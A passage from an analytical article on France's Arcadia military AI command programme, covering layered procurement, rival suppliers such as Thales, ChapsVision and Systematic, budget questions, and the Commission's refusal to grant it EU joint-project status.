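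### Buying a system in layers

La Lettre's summary doesn't list the layers Thales plans to bid on. A likely division is the field servers and their links, the platform that stores and combines the data, the AI models, the applications officers see, and the work of making them all run together. The state could buy each from a different company.

The advantage is that it can choose the best supplier for each layer and replace one while keeping the others. The drawback is coordination. When a tank disappears from the map, the map's developer can blame the data platform, and the platform's operator can blame the link. Someone needs the authority and expertise to settle such arguments quickly. If the DGA and the general staff don't do it, they'll have to pay a contractor to.

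Layers also make a tight schedule riskier. As an invented example, suppose that five suppliers each have an 80% chance of delivering by a certain date, and that their delays are independent. The chance that all five are on time is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Giving every layer to Thales would not raise this to 80%, because the company would still have to build five things. But one manager could move engineers to whichever part was running late. That is the best argument for a single main contractor, and it gets stronger as the end of 2027 approaches. It would also restore the arrangement that Justel said the Army wanted to leave behind, in which one manufacturer controls everything.

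### The competitors

ChapsVision's strength is combining and searching data, and the domestic intelligence service chose it to replace Palantir for that work. That experience is relevant to Arcadia's data platform, but less so to running a battle. An investigator looking for links between bank transfers and phone numbers can usually wait a minute for an answer, but in a battle a vehicle may have moved by then.

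Systematic has nearly the opposite profile. Its SitaWare is already command software, and the French Army is introducing it, so many officers will know it before Arcadia arrives. The company is Danish, which some in Paris may count against it, but which could help if France wants to persuade its neighbours that Arcadia is European.

These companies could work together. Thales and Systematic partnered to provide air defence for Denmark, with Systematic contributing command software and Thales its air-defence expertise. There is no sign that they plan to do the same for Arcadia, but they could compete for one layer and cooperate on another.

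### Taking part in a trial and holding a contract

News reports often call Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus the developers of Arcadia. Rommen, for example, writes that they "helped develop" it, which is a fair summary of Justel's remarks. But a company can help with a prototype without having a contract to supply the finished system, and companies regularly lend software and engineers to a trial in the hope of a sale. Thales also says that land forces are trying CoSITA, its software for merging drone detections into a single map, but such a trial doesn't commit an army to buy the software.

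| Company | Did Justel name it as a developer? | Known dealings with the French state | Competing for Arcadia contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Yes | Shared the main Artemis contract with Atos | Yes, on every layer |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Agreement covering AI across the ministry | Unclear |
| Airbus | Yes | Agreement on AI for military systems | Unclear |
| Safran.AI | Yes | Has supplied image-analysis software | Unclear |
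| ChapsVision | No | Chosen to replace Palantir at the DGSI | Yes |
| Systematic | No | Supplies SitaWare to the Army | Yes |

The agreement with Mistral AI covers the whole ministry and is not specific to Arcadia. Thierry lists uses as varied as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and operating Pendragon, the robotic unit. The ministry could presumably use Mistral's models in Arcadia under the same agreement, without a separate purchase, but the agreement is not evidence that it has chosen them for Arcadia.

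The same caution applies to Airbus. Its agreement on AI for military systems is broader than Arcadia. The agreement allows Airbus to supply software or engineers, but it is not proof that the company has won the work on any of Arcadia's layers.

In early October, La Lettre still described companies competing for Arcadia's contracts, so the main contracts had probably not been awarded yet. Smaller contracts must have existed in some form, because somebody paid for the servers and engineers in the trials. The money could have come from the Artemis contract, the ministry's research funds or the companies themselves.

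If the state had still not chosen its main suppliers when the armed forces presented Arcadia on 29 September, it had 15 months, until the end of 2027, to choose them, connect their products, check the result and train a first headquarters. NATO needed about as long, from March 2025 to June 2026, to reach full technical capability after finalising its purchase of a product that American forces had used for years. France's date is possible for a single headquarters, especially if the prototype is good, but it leaves very little time to deal with a disputed contract or a failed test.

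### What it will cost

La Lettre describes Arcadia as a "multi-billion-euro programme". That is a rough scale and doesn't show which years or equipment the sum covers.

The Pentagon's main Maven contract with Palantir has a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion through 2029. At several billion, Arcadia would cost more for a much smaller force, but the two sums probably cover different things. Palantir's contract is mainly for software, whereas Arcadia's cost may include field servers, communications, installation in vehicles and many years of maintenance. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether such items account for the difference.

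The sum is large for military AI in France. The military spending law for 2024–2030 originally planned €413 billion for defence, of which the ministry meant to spend about €2 billion on AI. If Arcadia cost €2 billion, the lowest figure that fits La Lettre's description, it would cost as much as the entire AI budget. It will therefore have to draw on money for networks and command systems too, or on the increases the government has added since.

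It is unclear how much the updated military spending law and the 2027 budget set aside for Arcadia. The closest public commitment is Gen. Schill's promise in April that resources for Artemis would grow. That money may help Arcadia, but Artemis also serves military intelligence, so the two budgets can't be treated as one.

A spending law sets a plan for several years, but however generous it is, parliament must still vote the funds in each year's budget. That budget separates commitments from payments. If the ministry signed a €1 billion contract in 2027 and paid €100 million of it that year, the 2027 budget would need €1 billion in commitments but only €100 million in payments. Arcadia could therefore look well or poorly funded depending on which figure a politician quoted. France also elects a new president in the spring of 2027, several months before the earliest date for entry into service,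 and the winner may have other priorities.

European loans could ease the pressure. On 4 December, France received its first €2.3 billion from SAFE, an EU programme that lends member states money for defence, according to the European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026). That was 15% of the €15 billion France can borrow. SAFE can finance military AI, but there is no reported link between this payment and Arcadia, and France must repay the loans.

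### The European bid that failed

La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that a European fund turned Arcadia down as "too typically French". The fund was very probably the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP). According to German government notes that Politico saw and TNW relayed, Brussels had initially earmarked €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia. The European Commission then decided that Arcadia fell short of the requirements for becoming a "European Defence Project of Common Interest", a status for defence projects that several countries undertake together. This status makes a project eligible for EDIP money (Singsit, *EU Council approves five joint defence projects for EDIP funding*, 2026).

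The Commission presented its five choices on 3 July, as Euronews' *Commission unveils five joint defence projects to spur EU teamwork* (2026) reported, and the member states' governments approved them in the Council on 28 September. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) lists them:

- DECODER, for drones
- IMSD, for defence at sea and on the seabed
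- SPACE, for space
- EU-FIAMD, for connected air and missile defence
- Eastern Flank Watch, for the EU's eastern border

Each has between 17 and 28 participants. These are probably countries, since the EU has 27 members and Norway also takes part in EDIP. La Lettre's figure of about ten per successful bid may count companies instead. Or La Lettre may have been writing about a different call for bids, in which case Arcadia lost twice.

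Arcadia was an unusual candidate on either count. The companies Justel named were all French or partly French. Several governments had expressed interest, according to Justel, but none had publicly joined the project. "Too French" describes fairly well why a fund for joint projects would turn Arcadia down.

The lost money hardly matters. EDIP is giving the five projects €325 million, an average of €65 million each. Arcadia's €3.3 million would have been about 1% of the total and would have covered less than 0.2% of a €2 billion programme. Even the winners will pay for most of their work themselves, since Großwald puts the size of each project at up to €80 billion.

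The status would have been worth more than the grant because it would have let France present Arcadia to other governments as a European project endorsed by the Commission, just when Berlin was worrying about a new dependence on French companies. TNW makes a similar point about the signal the refusal sends.

According to the German notes, France tried to keep the €3.3 million and then criticised the Commission's assessment. The French ministry did not answer Politico's questions. In June, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, had told the Senate that her ministry fully supported Arcadia, so there is no sign that the programme depends on Brussels.

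The Commission left open the possibility of a new application once the project is more mature. Maturity alone probably won't be enough, because Arcadia lacked partners. Germany is the obvious candidate, but when Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz named Arcadia in their July declaration, they added "as well as comparable German solutions", which commits Berlin to very little. Denmark and the Netherlands also want alternatives to Palantir, and a contract for Systematic would give the programme a Danish supplier.

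But partners who pay for a system will want a say in how it changes. If France included enough European partners in a bid to satisfy Brussels, it would need their consent for some decisions about its own command software, which would make Arcadia slightly less sovereign.
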